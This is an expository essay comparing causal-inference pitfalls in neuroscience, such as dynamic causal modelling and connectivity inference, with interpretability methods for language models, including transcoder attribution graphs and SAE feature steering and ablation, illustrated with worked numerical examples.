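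Friston and colleagues then checked the shortcut by fitting all 64 models separately. The two sets of scores matched reasonably well, but only after the researchers subtracted 45.8 from the log evidence for each connection. That is a very large correction, since a difference of 3 counts as strong evidence. They say it should not strictly have been necessary and attribute it to the way their algorithm handles parameters over time. Among models with the correct number of connections, the true one scored highest under both methods. The researchers had generated the data from the same kind of equations that they fitted, so the simulation tested the search but not whether real brains follow those equations.

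### The dispute over model selection

Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues published a critique of DCM arguing that the number of possible models explodes, that the selection procedure may not be valid, and that researchers have not validated the models properly. It drew two commentaries, one by Breakspear and one by DCM's developers, Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013), titled *Model selection and gobbledygook*. In *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013), Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues welcomed the debate, which they considered long overdue.

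Other neuroscientists also disagreed about fit. Model evidence ranks models against each other, so the best one might explain very little of the signal. In the discussion on his blog, Poldrack took the reply to mean that a model could explain 0.1% of the variance and still be acceptable if the alternatives were worse. He called this "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded". His own group had given up on DCM because the models fitted so badly, although the group's experiments used rapid sequences of events, which suit DCM poorly. Micah Allen, who defended DCM in the discussion, said that models of fMRI data explained 20 to 60% of the variance at best, and 6 to 12% in his own experiment.

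Allen quoted the developers' argument that a model with a poor fit can still be the best choice. If the data are pure noise, the best model finds no signal, and a model that fits the noise closely is worse. This is correct, but it also shows why a model's winning the comparison is not enough reason to trust it. According to Bielczyk and colleagues, poor data can favour the simplest model whatever the truth is. They recommend including a null model, with all the connections of interest set to zero, and checking how much variance the winning model explains.

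Stephan and colleagues agree that a good fit cannot show that a model is valid, because a sufficiently complex model can fit anything. They say the evidence for validity has to come from elsewhere, such as simulations or independent measurements, and they give the epileptic rats as one example.

### Why the best model in a set can be wrong

Stephan and colleagues, who defend DCM, write that "models are never true" and that selection finds the most useful of the plausible candidates. The winning model's probability depends on which other models are in the set, and can change when the researcher adds or removes some. Even so, when a paper reports the winning model's connections, readers are likely to take them as a claim about the brain.

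Colombo and Weinberger question why the highest-scoring models should be taken as the true causal ones. Two variables can predict each other well because they share a cause, and balancing fit against complexity doesn't distinguish this case from one influencing the other.

The same problem arises with A and B, the two units from earlier that correlated at 0.50 because of a shared cause, C. Suppose a researcher has 100 independent samples of A and B but no recording of C, and compares three simple linear models: A drives B, B drives A, and no connection. The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to the evidence, favours either connection over none by about 12 log units. This margin is four times the threshold for strong evidence, and it grows with more data. The two directions score exactly the same. All three models are wrong because none of them includes C.

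DCM's inputs and equations over time can break the tie between the two directions, but comparing evidence cannot reveal that C is missing. Models must explain the same data before their evidence can be compared, and in DCM for fMRI the data are the signals from the chosen regions. Adding C changes the data. Stephan and colleagues therefore state that the method cannot compare models with different numbers of regions. (EEG is different, because the data come from the same electrodes however many sources the model contains.)

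The choice of regions is often somewhat arbitrary. Researchers usually choose the ones that respond significantly to the task. In the discussion on Poldrack's blog, Tal Yarkoni pointed out that a larger sample makes more regions significant, so a study that found six regions might have found 15 with twice as many people.

Anatomical data can help, but less than one might expect. Colombo and Weinberger describe a 2009 study of four visual regions that compared 62 versions of one model. Most versions used the probability of a fibre tract between two regions to set the prior for that connection. Seven of the ten best versions, including the top six, used this information in the way the researchers expected to be right. As Colombo and Weinberger point out, the fibre tracts improved the estimates of connection strength, but the researchers had already decided which connections could exist.

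Another weakness is that choosing a single best model is unreliable when there are many candidates, because several may have nearly the same evidence. In *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010) suggest comparing families of models, such as all those with a connection from A to B against all those without, and averaging the estimates within a family. Suppose the best of 1,000 models has a probability of only 1%, but the models with the connection have a combined probability of 90%. The connection is then well supported within the set, even though no single model is. But if every model in both families omits C, the 90% may still be due to C.

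### Missing regions, assumed inputs and blood flow

In 2011, a journal published an exchange between Friston and three defenders of Granger causality for fMRI, including a rejoinder from Roebroeck, Formisano and Goebel (2011), *Reply to Friston and David*. Friston (2011) quotes and answers several of their objections in *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality*.

The first objection was that a model with only a few regions can produce false connections because it ignores the others. Friston calls the idea that leaving out key regions gives misleading answers a misconception. Effective connectivity includes influence that passes through other regions, so a connection from X to Z can be correct even if the signal travels through an omitted region Y. This reasoning is right for a chain from X to Y to Z, but it does not cover an omitted region that drives both X and Z.

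Friston adds that experimental inputs can stand in for signals from omitted regions. This should work when the omitted region's activity simply follows the stimulus, but not when it varies for other reasons. *Network discovery with DCM*, published the same year, states more cautiously that searching all the models rules out a false connection caused by a common input only if the full model includes the source of that input.

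Roebroeck and colleagues also objected that the results depend heavily on which inputs the researcher assumes. In the two-region example, region 2 settled at 0.4 because region 1 drove it. It would also settle at 0.4 if the regions were unconnected and the picture drove region 2 directly with a strength of 0.4. A signal that passes through region 1 arrives later, by about a second if the equations count time in seconds. But Stephan and colleagues report that the blood-flow part of the model can compensate for timing errors of up to about a second, so a scan may contain little information about which explanation is right. Friston accepts that estimates depend on the model and says that researchers can test alternative models by comparing the evidence for each.

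The third objection concerned the assumptions needed to remove the effect of blood flow. Friston answers that DCM fits the blood response and the connections together, so uncertainty about the blood response carries over into uncertainty about the connections. He also says any blood-flow model that is flexible enough will do, because the choice between them hardly changes the estimated connections.

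Daniel Handwerker reported a counterexample in the discussion on Poldrack's blog. The fMRI signal dips below its starting level after its peak, and Handwerker found that a modest, realistic difference in the size of this dip could reverse the direction that DCM estimates. He described the analysis as something of a toy. Allen replied that researchers can replace the blood-flow model and compare the evidence for each version. That is a reasonable remedy for someone who suspects a problem, but Handwerker was concerned that most users rely on the default model.

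Friston criticized Granger causality because its regressions can find connections that do not exist when there are three or more regions. In his example, region 2 has no direct connection to region 1, but the regression coefficient from region 2 to region 1 is −0.044 because activity has time to pass from region 2 through region 3 to region 1 between scans. Equations in continuous time avoid this error because they describe what happens between scans.

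### Attribution graphs

Anyone who has a language model's weights has its equations and doesn't need to guess them. Researchers still fit substitutes for the MLPs because many MLP neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One such substitute, a transcoder, learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features out of many. An SAE also uses a few active features, but it reconstructs the activations at one point in the model.

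In 2025, Anthropic researchers used transcoders to build attribution graphs. Each of their features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph describes a single prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt, then build a substitute in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. Two adjustments make the substitute reproduce the original run exactly:

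- They hold the attention heads' weights over earlier tokens, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at the values from the original run.
- At every layer and token they add an error term, which is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's.

With these values held constant, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

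edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w*ₛₜ measures how strongly the direction that *s* writes matches the direction that *t* reads, after the attention heads have carried it to the right token. Suppose *s* has an activation of 3 and the match is 0.5. The edge is then 1.5. If another feature contributes −0.4 and the error terms contribute 0.6, the total input to *t* is 1.7.

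Unlike a correlation, this edge has a direction and follows from the arithmetic of the substitute. But the graph does not show what caused the error terms, which contain everything the transcoders failed to reproduce. In the example, their contribution equals more than a third of the input to *t*. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so if a feature matters because it makes a head attend to a certain name, no edge represents that influence.

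An error term of zero would not guarantee that the edges are right. Suppose an MLP's output always equals its first input, *x*₁, and a second input, *x*₂, happens to have the same value as *x*₁ throughout the training text. A transcoder that computes

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

reproduces the MLP perfectly whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. If training ends with *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, the graph has an edge from whatever produced *x*₂ and none from whatever produced *x*₁. Yet raising *x*₁ by 1 in the original model raises the output by 1, and raising *x*₂ does nothing. The transcoder learned from recorded inputs and outputs, so it can confuse two causes that always coincide. A DCM has the same difficulty when two explanations predict the same scan.

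### Connection weights for all prompts

Researchers also want to know which features are connected in general, not just on one prompt. The simplest measure is how well the direction one feature writes matches the direction a later feature reads, without any attention heads in between. This number comes from the transcoder's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. But there are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream, so many pairs overlap slightly by accident. Some of these pairs are never active on the same text, so their connection has no effect.

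The Anthropic researchers reduce this interference by using statistics about how features activate together. One version multiplies the weight *V*ₛₜ by the average activation of the source, counting each token in proportion to the activation of the target:

*V*ₛₜ × E[*a*ₛ *a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ].

Two sources can connect to the same target with the same weight, say 0.5, and still have very different adjusted weights. If the first has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, its adjusted weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the second also has an activation of 2, but only on occasions that make up 1% of the target's total activation, its adjusted weight is 0.01. Raising either source by 1 would add 0.5 to the target's input through its direct connection. The adjusted weight therefore measures how much a source typically contributes on the texts in the sample, not how strongly the target would respond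 to a change in the source.

The adjustment brings co-activation into a method that otherwise avoids it. This causes fewer problems than in a graph of correlations, because two features whose directions don't match get a weight of zero however often they are active together. But the adjusted weights depend on the corpus. The second source's weight could rise a hundredfold in a different kind of text where that source is common, even though the model hasn't changed.

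### Testing the substitute on the original

In the example, the attribution graph predicts that removing *s* from the original model will reduce the input to *t* from 1.7 to 0.2. A researcher can test this by subtracting what *s* writes from the original model's activations, letting the rest of the model run, and measuring the change in the direction that *t* reads. The Anthropic researchers tested their graphs with perturbations of this kind. If the input to *t* falls only to 1.0, the edge had the right sign but overstated the effect. The prediction can fail because the real MLPs respond differently from the transcoders, or because the attention heads, which are no longer held constant, shift to other tokens.

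Neuroscientists can rarely run such a test on the brain they scanned. Poldrack wanted DCM estimates that could predict another kind of measurement, such as EEG or behaviour. In the same discussion, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte proposed a competition on simulated data, with the true connections known but hidden from the entrants, and Poldrack agreed. Kriegeskorte warned that each method might win when the simulation matched its assumptions.

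| | Dynamic causal model | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| What the substitute describes | Neural activity and blood flow in a few regions | One run of the model, with transcoders in place of MLPs |
| What researchers fit | Connection strengths and blood-flow parameters, to fMRI signals | Transcoders, to the recorded inputs and outputs of MLPs |
| What an edge measures | How activity in one region changes activity in another | How much one feature contributes to another's input |
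| Where the unexplained part goes | Noise | Error terms |
| How to test an edge | Independent measurements, often in animals | Changing the feature in the original model |

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine it uniquely. Bielczyk and colleagues warn that the connection strengths in large DCMs are often not identifiable, because many combinations of them have the same or similar evidence. An AI researcher looking for the mechanism behind a behaviour can have the same problem, even with a tiny network.

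XOR is a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can be computed by a circuit with two gates that each read both inputs and a third gate that combines their outputs. If each gate can compute any of the 16 functions of two binary inputs, there are 16³, or 4,096, possible circuits, of which 168 compute XOR. Many of these are trivial because one of the three gates computes XOR or its opposite by itself. Excluding them leaves 16. One has a gate that detects "at least one input is 1", another that detects "not both are 1", and a third that requires both. Another has one gate for each of the two cases in which the inputs differ, and a third gate that accepts either.

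No record of inputs and outputs can distinguish between these circuits. Recording their gates can, because the gates' activity differs between the two. This is a major advantage of AI models over brains, but more than one circuit may still explain a network's behaviour. Suppose a network contains two copies of the "at least one" gate and two copies of the "not both" gate, and outputs 1 when at least one copy of each is on. One gate of each kind is enough to compute XOR, so the network contains four smallest circuits. Two researchers could each find one, with no gates in common, and each could correctly report that their circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.

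## Errors that remain when every unit is recorded

Inferring causes from activations may go wrong even when every unit is recorded. This matters for interpretability because people usually think it escapes the problems of brain research on the grounds that anyone who runs a language model can record all of its activations. Mehler and Kording's main objection, for instance, concerned unrecorded neurons. But Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, gave sophisticated inference methods unlimited data from every neuron in a circuit, and the methods still inferred connections between unconnected neurons.

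### False connections in a ring of neurons

Das and Fiete simulated a ring of neurons. Every neuron had the same pattern of connections to the others, and a single number scaled all connection strengths. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they compared weak connections, as in sensory circuits, with medium ones that amplify the input and strong ones that let the circuit hold a memory.

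When connections are strong, the activity forms evenly spaced bumps, each a group of neighbouring neurons that are active together. The whole pattern drifts around the ring, so neurons in different bumps become active and fall silent at the same time, even if they are not connected. A wide range of methods inferred connections between such unconnected neurons.

Strong connections produce these correlations because influence also travels by indirect routes. *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Pernice, Staude and colleagues, 2011) shows that in a simplified linear network, the covariance of two neurons is a sum over all the routes that link them, including routes from a common source to both. The contribution of routes with *n* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to λⁿ, where λ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix and must be below 1. Routes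 with ten steps contribute almost nothing if λ is 0.1, but their factor is still about 0.35 if λ is 0.9. Real circuits may well be strongly recurrent. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, a network model fitted to brain recordings reproduced the statistics of the covariances between neurons only when its recurrence was strong.

Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, rebuilt the ring in Das and Fiete's strongest regime, with 100 neurons and eight minutes of simulated activity, and measured the size of the errors. If *W* is the matrix of true connections and *Ŵ* the inferred matrix, rescaled to match, the error is

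Δ = ‖*W* − *Ŵ*‖ / ‖*W*‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect result scores 0, and guessing that there are no connections at all scores 1.

Yoon compared four methods. A generalized linear model (GLM), a standard tool for spike data, predicts each neuron's firing rate from the recent spikes of the others. Yoon's own method trains a neural network to make the same prediction, and learns how neurons respond to one another instead of assuming a formula. The other two, sequence factorisation and tensor component analysis, look for groups of neurons that are active together. Neither was designed to infer connections, so Yoon used the correlations within the groups as a rough proxy. The errors below are for neurons that fire whenever their input crosses a threshold. A version with random firing gave similar numbers.

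| Method | Several bumps | Several bumps, steered by an outside input | One bump, steered by an outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.125 |
| Yoon's neural network | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| Sequence factorisation | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.374 |
| Tensor component analysis | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.362 |

The GLM came closest among the older methods, but it still inferred connections between neurons that had weak connections or none. In a ring with a single bump, fewer unconnected neurons are active together, and the GLM's error was about half as large. That ring also has different wiring, so correlation may not explain the whole difference. Yoon's network reduced the error by about three quarters in the first ring, which suggests that a more flexible model helps. But it also had the advantage of assuming, correctly for the ring, that the connection from A to B is as strong as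 the one from B to A.

### How the wrong model creates a connection

Das and Fiete attribute the false connections to a mismatch between the circuit's true dynamics and the fitted model. If neurons A and B correlate only because C drives both, a method applied to recordings of all three should "explain away" the correlation and find no connection between A and B. This can work very well when the model suits the circuit. Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger (2015), in *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, fitted a GLM to a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons and misclassified fewer than 1% of the connections under ideal conditions.

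The GLM's assumptions fit the ring less well. In Yoon's version with random firing, a neuron's firing rate rises in proportion to how far its input exceeds a threshold, but the GLM assumes it rises exponentially with the input. Das and Fiete consider some mismatch inevitable in any model of a real circuit.

Three variables are enough to show how a mismatch turns into a false connection. Let *U* have a standard normal distribution, and let a response *R* equal its cube. A bystander *V* also depends on *U* but has no effect on *R*:

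*R* = *U*³, *V* = *U*³ + noise of variance 2.

A researcher records all three and fits a linear regression of *R* on *U* and *V*. As the sample grows, the weight on *V* approaches 0.75. The correct weight is 0, because changing *V* does not affect *R*.

The best linear prediction of *U*³ from *U* is 3*U*, which leaves a remainder of *U*³ − 3*U* with a variance of 6. *V* contains the same remainder plus its own noise, and together these have a variance of 8. *V* is therefore a good proxy for the part of the response that is not linear in *U*, and the regression gives it a weight of 6/8, or 0.75.

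The more strongly the bystander correlates with the response, the larger its false weight. Here the correlation between *V* and *R* is 0.94. Raising the noise variance from 2 to 18 lowers the correlation to 0.67 and the false weight to 0.25. Collecting more data would not remove the false weight in either case.

Testing the regression on new data would not reveal the mistake. *U* alone explains 60% of the variance of *R*, and *U* and *V* together explain 90%, so the model with the false connection predicts much better. Yoon's results also show that prediction is a poor guide to wiring. Steering the bumps with an outside input made the spikes easier to predict, but the connection errors of the GLM and the neural network rose slightly. When Yoon hid some neurons and gave the neural network extra units to represent them, adding more of these units kept improving prediction, but the connection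 error levelled off or rose.

A researcher who knew that the response was cubic could add *U*³ to the regression, and the weight on *V* would drop to 0. Comparing only samples with the same value of *U* would also work, because *R* does not vary among them. Adjusting for *U* is therefore correct, but linear regression removes only the part of *R* that *U* predicts linearly. Partial correlation has the same limitation, and the partial correlation of *R* and *V* given *U* is 0.87.

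### Recording the network away from equilibrium

Das and Fiete's remedy is to push the network far from its usual pattern of activity with a simple suppressive input. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) recommends recording shortly after the push. This probably helps because influence has not yet had time to travel along long indirect routes, so the correlations mainly reflect direct connections. The experimenter also doesn't have to stimulate and track neurons individually.

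Medical Xpress quotes Das and Fiete as suggesting that, with enough of these data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated algorithms do at equilibrium. Their 2019 preprint, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also proposes injecting strong noise. In the example with *U* and *V*, injecting noise of variance 16 into *V* would lower the false weight from 0.75 to 0.25.

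The published article says only that the remedy "might ameliorate" the problem. The remedy is also a crude intervention, so it does not show that connections can be inferred from undisturbed activity.

### Repeatable estimates that are wrong

A model of the right form can also give the wrong connections if it is not identifiable. In *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026) studied models that explain a neuron's activity by its coupling to other recorded neurons, its tuning to a stimulus, and hidden factors that represent unrecorded neurons. Unlike in Das and Fiete's setting, some neurons are unrecorded, but the model includes a term for them.

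Leaving out the stimulus, suppose that a hidden factor *z* with variance 1 affects two neurons:

*y*₂ = *z* + *e*₂, *y*₁ = *a* *y*₂ + *l* *z* + *e*₁.

The noise *e*₂ has variance 1. The true coupling *a* is 0, the influence *l* of *z* on *y*₁ is 1, and the noise *e*₁ has variance 1. Both neurons then have variance 2, and their covariance is 1. But the variances and covariance would be the same if *a* were 0.5, *l* were 0 and *e*₁ had variance 1.5. They would also be the same for any *a* between 0 and 0.5, with *l* and the variance of *e*₁ adjusted to match, so no recording of the two neurons can determine which values are right.

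A similar ambiguity affects models of real circuits. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, models of motor cortex reproduced the observed activity about as well with no recurrent connections as with strong ones, because the external inputs could change to compensate.

Agreement between fits from different starting points is no evidence that an estimate is correct. Sachdeva and colleagues fitted their model from 30 random starting points and got nearly the same answer each time, with coupling too strong and tuning too weak. They then spread 30 starting points along a range of equally good solutions, but the fits still clustered near the solution that attributed as much variance as possible to the neuron's private noise. In the two-neuron example, that solution is the false coupling of 0.5.

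Sachdeva and colleagues reduce the error by first selecting which coupling and tuning parameters are zero and then estimating the rest. In the example, if a researcher knows that *a* is 0, *l* must be 1. For the static version of their model, they prove that knowing which parameters are zero makes the rest identifiable if there are at least as many zeros as hidden factors and a certain matrix has full rank.

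In simulations of that version, giving the procedure the true zeros almost eliminated the errors, and inferring the zeros from the data reduced them substantially. Without first selecting which parameters to set to zero, the term for hidden factors barely helped. Combining selection and estimation in one step, with a penalty that pushes weak parameters towards zero, did not help either. In the version with time, inferring the zeros removed the errors in tuning but not those in coupling, so the remedy depends on how accurate the selection is.

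In real recordings from monkey visual cortex and rat auditory cortex, the method raised the estimated contribution of tuning relative to coupling, although coupling still contributed more. It had little effect on the estimates in rat hippocampus. Nobody knows the true values in these animals, so the evidence that the new estimates are more accurate comes from the simulations and the proof.

### What known weights settle

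The conditions that produce the error Das and Fiete describe also hold in a transformer. Many components read the same residual stream, so their activations are often strongly correlated. The computation is also nonlinear. An MLP neuron's output is not proportional to its input, attention multiplies together quantities computed from the text, and the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. A linear regression of one component's activation on the others therefore has the wrong form, and it can give weight to a component that has no effect on the first, even if the data include every component and billions of tokens.

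But researchers can read a transformer's wiring from its weights instead of inferring it from activity. The weights provide a formula for every component. A researcher who has the formula *R* = *U*³ can see that *V* isn't in it, or can change *V* and compute *R* again. Anyone who can record a model's activations normally has its weights too, since both require the model itself. Outsiders usually have neither for a closed commercial model.

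The architecture also gives the researcher many of the zeros that Sachdeva and colleagues had to infer, because components can't influence anything earlier in the computation and heads in the same layer can't influence each other. But it leaves open nearly every pair in which one component comes after the other, and for those the researcher has to use the weights.

A brain's wiring diagram specifies much less than a language model's file, because it omits how each neuron responds to its input. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes simulations in which one network had the full wiring of another but not its neurons' individual properties, such as their gains. The researchers adjusted these properties until the network matched the activity of a few recorded neurons, and it could then predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance.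 A language model's file contains the properties of every unit, so researchers don't need to fit them.

Known weights do not by themselves say how much one component influences another, because the influence depends on the text. Take a neuron

*B* = max(0, *U* + *V* − 1).

The weight on *V* is always 1, but raising *V* from 0 to 1 raises *B* by 1 if *U* is 1 and leaves *B* at 0 if *U* is 0. A general claim about *V*'s influence on *B* therefore needs a sample of texts and a choice of how far to change *V*. Suppose the change raises *B* by 1 on 30% of the texts in a corpus and has no effect on the others. The average influence is 0.30, and a test on 1,000 random texts would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.014. This error shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the error in the false weight of 0.75, although a different corpus could have a different average.

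The routes an influence takes are harder to work out than its total effect. Ten attention blocks and ten MLPs lie between an MLP in layer 2 and the output of layer 12. A signal can pass through each one or bypass it along the residual stream, which gives 2²⁰ routes, or about a million, even at a single token position. Changing the layer 2 MLP's output and rerunning the model on the same text gives the exact total effect for that text. Dividing this total between the routes requires further choices, because a nonlinear network's separate route effects generally don't add up to the total.

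Researchers also want a description much shorter than the full list of weights, and producing one can reintroduce the errors of fitted models. Suppose an MLP computes *U*³ from *U*, and an earlier layer has already written *V* into the residual stream. A transcoder that cannot reproduce the cube accurately may read *V* instead, and the attribution graph will then contain a false edge from *V*. Changing *V* in the original model would show that the edge is false.

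## Feature activity compared with the effect of changing a feature

Researchers often use recorded activity to decide which part of a model to change. For example, to make a model refuse more harmful requests, they record the activity of its SAE features on many prompts, rank the features by how closely their activity tracks refusal, and steer or ablate the top ones. They may rank features by correlation, by the difference in average activity between refused and answered prompts, or by the weights of a linear classifier. This approach assumes that changing the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour also changes the behaviour most.

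Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested this assumption in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* In one example, Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of coming next after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked the model's features with FDFI, which scores how important each feature is for predicting the output and allows for correlations between features. Ablating the top feature raised the probability to 35.3%. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. They picked the example after seeing their main results, using a rule that required their own method to have beaten FDFI on the task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

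### Two predictions for the same edit

Let *H* be the activations at one layer for a given prompt, and let *F*(*H*) be the output of interest, here the log-probability of the correct answer. The edit Δ(*H*) is what an intervention adds to the activations. Steering adds the same edit on every prompt, while ablation makes a larger edit on prompts where the feature is more active.

Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as the expected product of the edit and the gradient:

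α(Δ) = E[ Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*) ].

The gradient ∇*F* lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes. A single backward pass through the model, the calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient for every activation. If the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of an activation, and an edit lowers that activation by 2, the product of these numbers, −0.2, estimates the change in output. Researchers already use this product as a fast approximation to activation patching, but it is exact only for very small edits.

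To compare this with a correlation, Guo and colleagues turn the correlation into a prediction. They take a feature's score *S*, which measures how far the activations at the last token point in the feature's direction, and fit a linear probe, a regression of the output on *S*. Its slope is

β = cov(*S*, *F*) / var(*S*).

If an edit changes the score by *m* on average, the probe implies that the output will change by ρ(Δ) = β*m*. With a slope of β = 0.5, steering that raises the score by 2 should raise the output by 1.

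### Directions in which the prompts never vary

Suppose a researcher records two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, on two prompts. They are (0, 0) on the first prompt, where the output is 0, and (1, 0) on the second, where the output is 1. The output could equal *x*₁, *x*₁ + 5*x*₂ or *x*₁ − 5*x*₂. All three formulas fit the recordings perfectly because *x*₂ was 0 both times. Adding 1 to *x*₂ would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, and the researcher can't determine which from any statistic computed from the recordings.

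Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The activations in a set of prompts differ only along certain directions. If any part of the average edit lies outside those directions, then for an effect of any size, positive or negative, some function matches the model on every recorded prompt and produces that effect. The proof assumes that the researcher has no independent reason to rule out such functions.

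In their experiments, they grouped prompts by task, answer and length, so that differences in activations would not just reflect a different answer or a longer text. No group used for evaluation had more than 11 prompts. Eleven prompts can differ along at most ten directions, while the activation vector at a single token has between 768 and 4,096 entries. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside the recorded directions. This figure is high mostly because the groups were small. A large corpus would cover many more directions, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much of an edit would remain outside them in a study with millions of prompts.

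More prompts do not help when two activations always change together. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, two activations are always equal, *H* = (*X*, *X*), and the output equals the second one, *F* = *x*₂. A probe that reads the first activation predicts the output perfectly. Its slope of 1 implies that raising the first activation by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0 because the output does not depend on the first activation. The attribution is correct here because the product of the edit, (1, 0), and the gradient, (0, 1), is 0. The transcoder that learned to read *x*₂ in place of *x*₁ made the same mistake as this probe.

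### Three reasons for the gap

Guo and colleagues show that the difference between the two predictions always splits into three parts. Let *u* be the average edit and γ the average gradient. Let *v* be the change in all the activations that normally accompanies the change in score that the edit makes. Then

ρ − α = (ρ − *v*·γ) + (*v* − *u*)·γ − (α − *u*·γ).

The first bracket, which they call the Stein residual, compares the slope across prompts with the model's average sensitivity on each prompt. The two differ when the output depends nonlinearly on the activations.

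The middle part is the omitted-variable term. When a feature's score rises naturally, other activations usually rise with it, but an edit doesn't change them. For *H* = (*X*, *X*), *v* is (1, 1) and *u* is (1, 0), so this term is 1 and accounts for the whole gap.

The last bracket is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is 0 for steering because the edit is the same on every prompt. It may not be 0 for ablation, which makes its largest edits on the prompts where the feature is most active, because the model may be unusually sensitive or insensitive on those prompts.

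Guo and colleagues give an example of each. The table adds the change that one gets by making the edit and recomputing the output.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual average change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| (*X*, *X*) | *x*₂ | Add 1 to *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
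| 0 or 2, equally often | *x*²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Covariance of edit and gradient |

In the third example, the probe's prediction is correct and the attribution is twice the true effect. The output curve is steepest where the feature is 2 and flattens as the feature falls to 0, so the gradient at 2 overstates the drop in output. The gap between the two predictions therefore measures the probe's error only if the edit is small or the output is close to linear.

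### Results from four models and eleven tasks

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. They used eleven tasks, including naming capitals, adding numbers, giving the last letter of a word, and predicting which of two people's names comes next in a sentence. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

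| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's coefficient, median | Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation's effect | Probe predicts the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The first column of numbers is for features that FDFI selected, of which Llama-3.1-8B had only 23. In the median case, the probe implied an effect more than 20 times as large as the attribution. Noise in the probe's coefficient could also make the ratio of attribution to implied effect small, so Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equals the attribution. The simulated median ratios were typically between 7 and 23%, and all were above the observed ones. Noise therefore cannot explain the overall gap, although individual tests confirmed a gap in only 227 of 756 feature-task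 pairs.

The probe scores worse than a coin toss at predicting the sign of an effect, partly because of how Guo and colleagues count misses. The probe reads only the last token, so if a feature is active only at earlier tokens, ablating it leaves the score at the last token unchanged and the probe predicts an effect of exactly 0. Guo and colleagues count this as a miss whenever the real effect is not 0.

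A separate comparison of the probe with the attribution suggests how well the probe does when it predicts a non-negligible change. The attribution of an ablation was large enough to matter in 548 of the 756 pairs. In 213 of these, the feature was never active at the last token, and in 4 more the probe predicted a negligible change. In the remaining 331, the probe and the attribution had the same sign 217 times (66%), so the probe did better than chance but is still a poor guide to whether an ablation will raise or lower the output. Probes that read an average over all tokens rarely predicted 0, but they disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average.

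Gradients predicted the size of ablation effects less consistently than their sign. Within a task, the correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

### Large steps and the choice of features

For very small steering steps, the attribution was closer to the measured response than the probe's coefficient was in all 380 cases. This test does little more than check that the gradient was computed correctly, because the median change in the answer's probability was below 0.1%. Guo and colleagues planned this test and the single-feature ablations in advance, and added tests with larger steps after seeing the main results.

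In these later tests they scaled each step to the feature's highest recorded activation. With a step of that size, the measured response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24% of the features FDFI selected, depending on the model. With a step five times as large, this happened for 65 to 74%. At the larger step, the attribution was still nearly always closer to the measured response than the probe's coefficient was, but neither was accurate.

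The probe also distorts the ranking of features, which would not happen if it exaggerated every effect by the same factor. Guo and colleagues tested how often each measure ranked the most responsive feature first across 28 combinations of a model and a task. With a step of one maximum activation, the attribution did so in 16 combinations, FDFI in 3 and the probe's coefficient in 1, while random choice would do so in about 3. With the largest step, the attribution did so in only 5.

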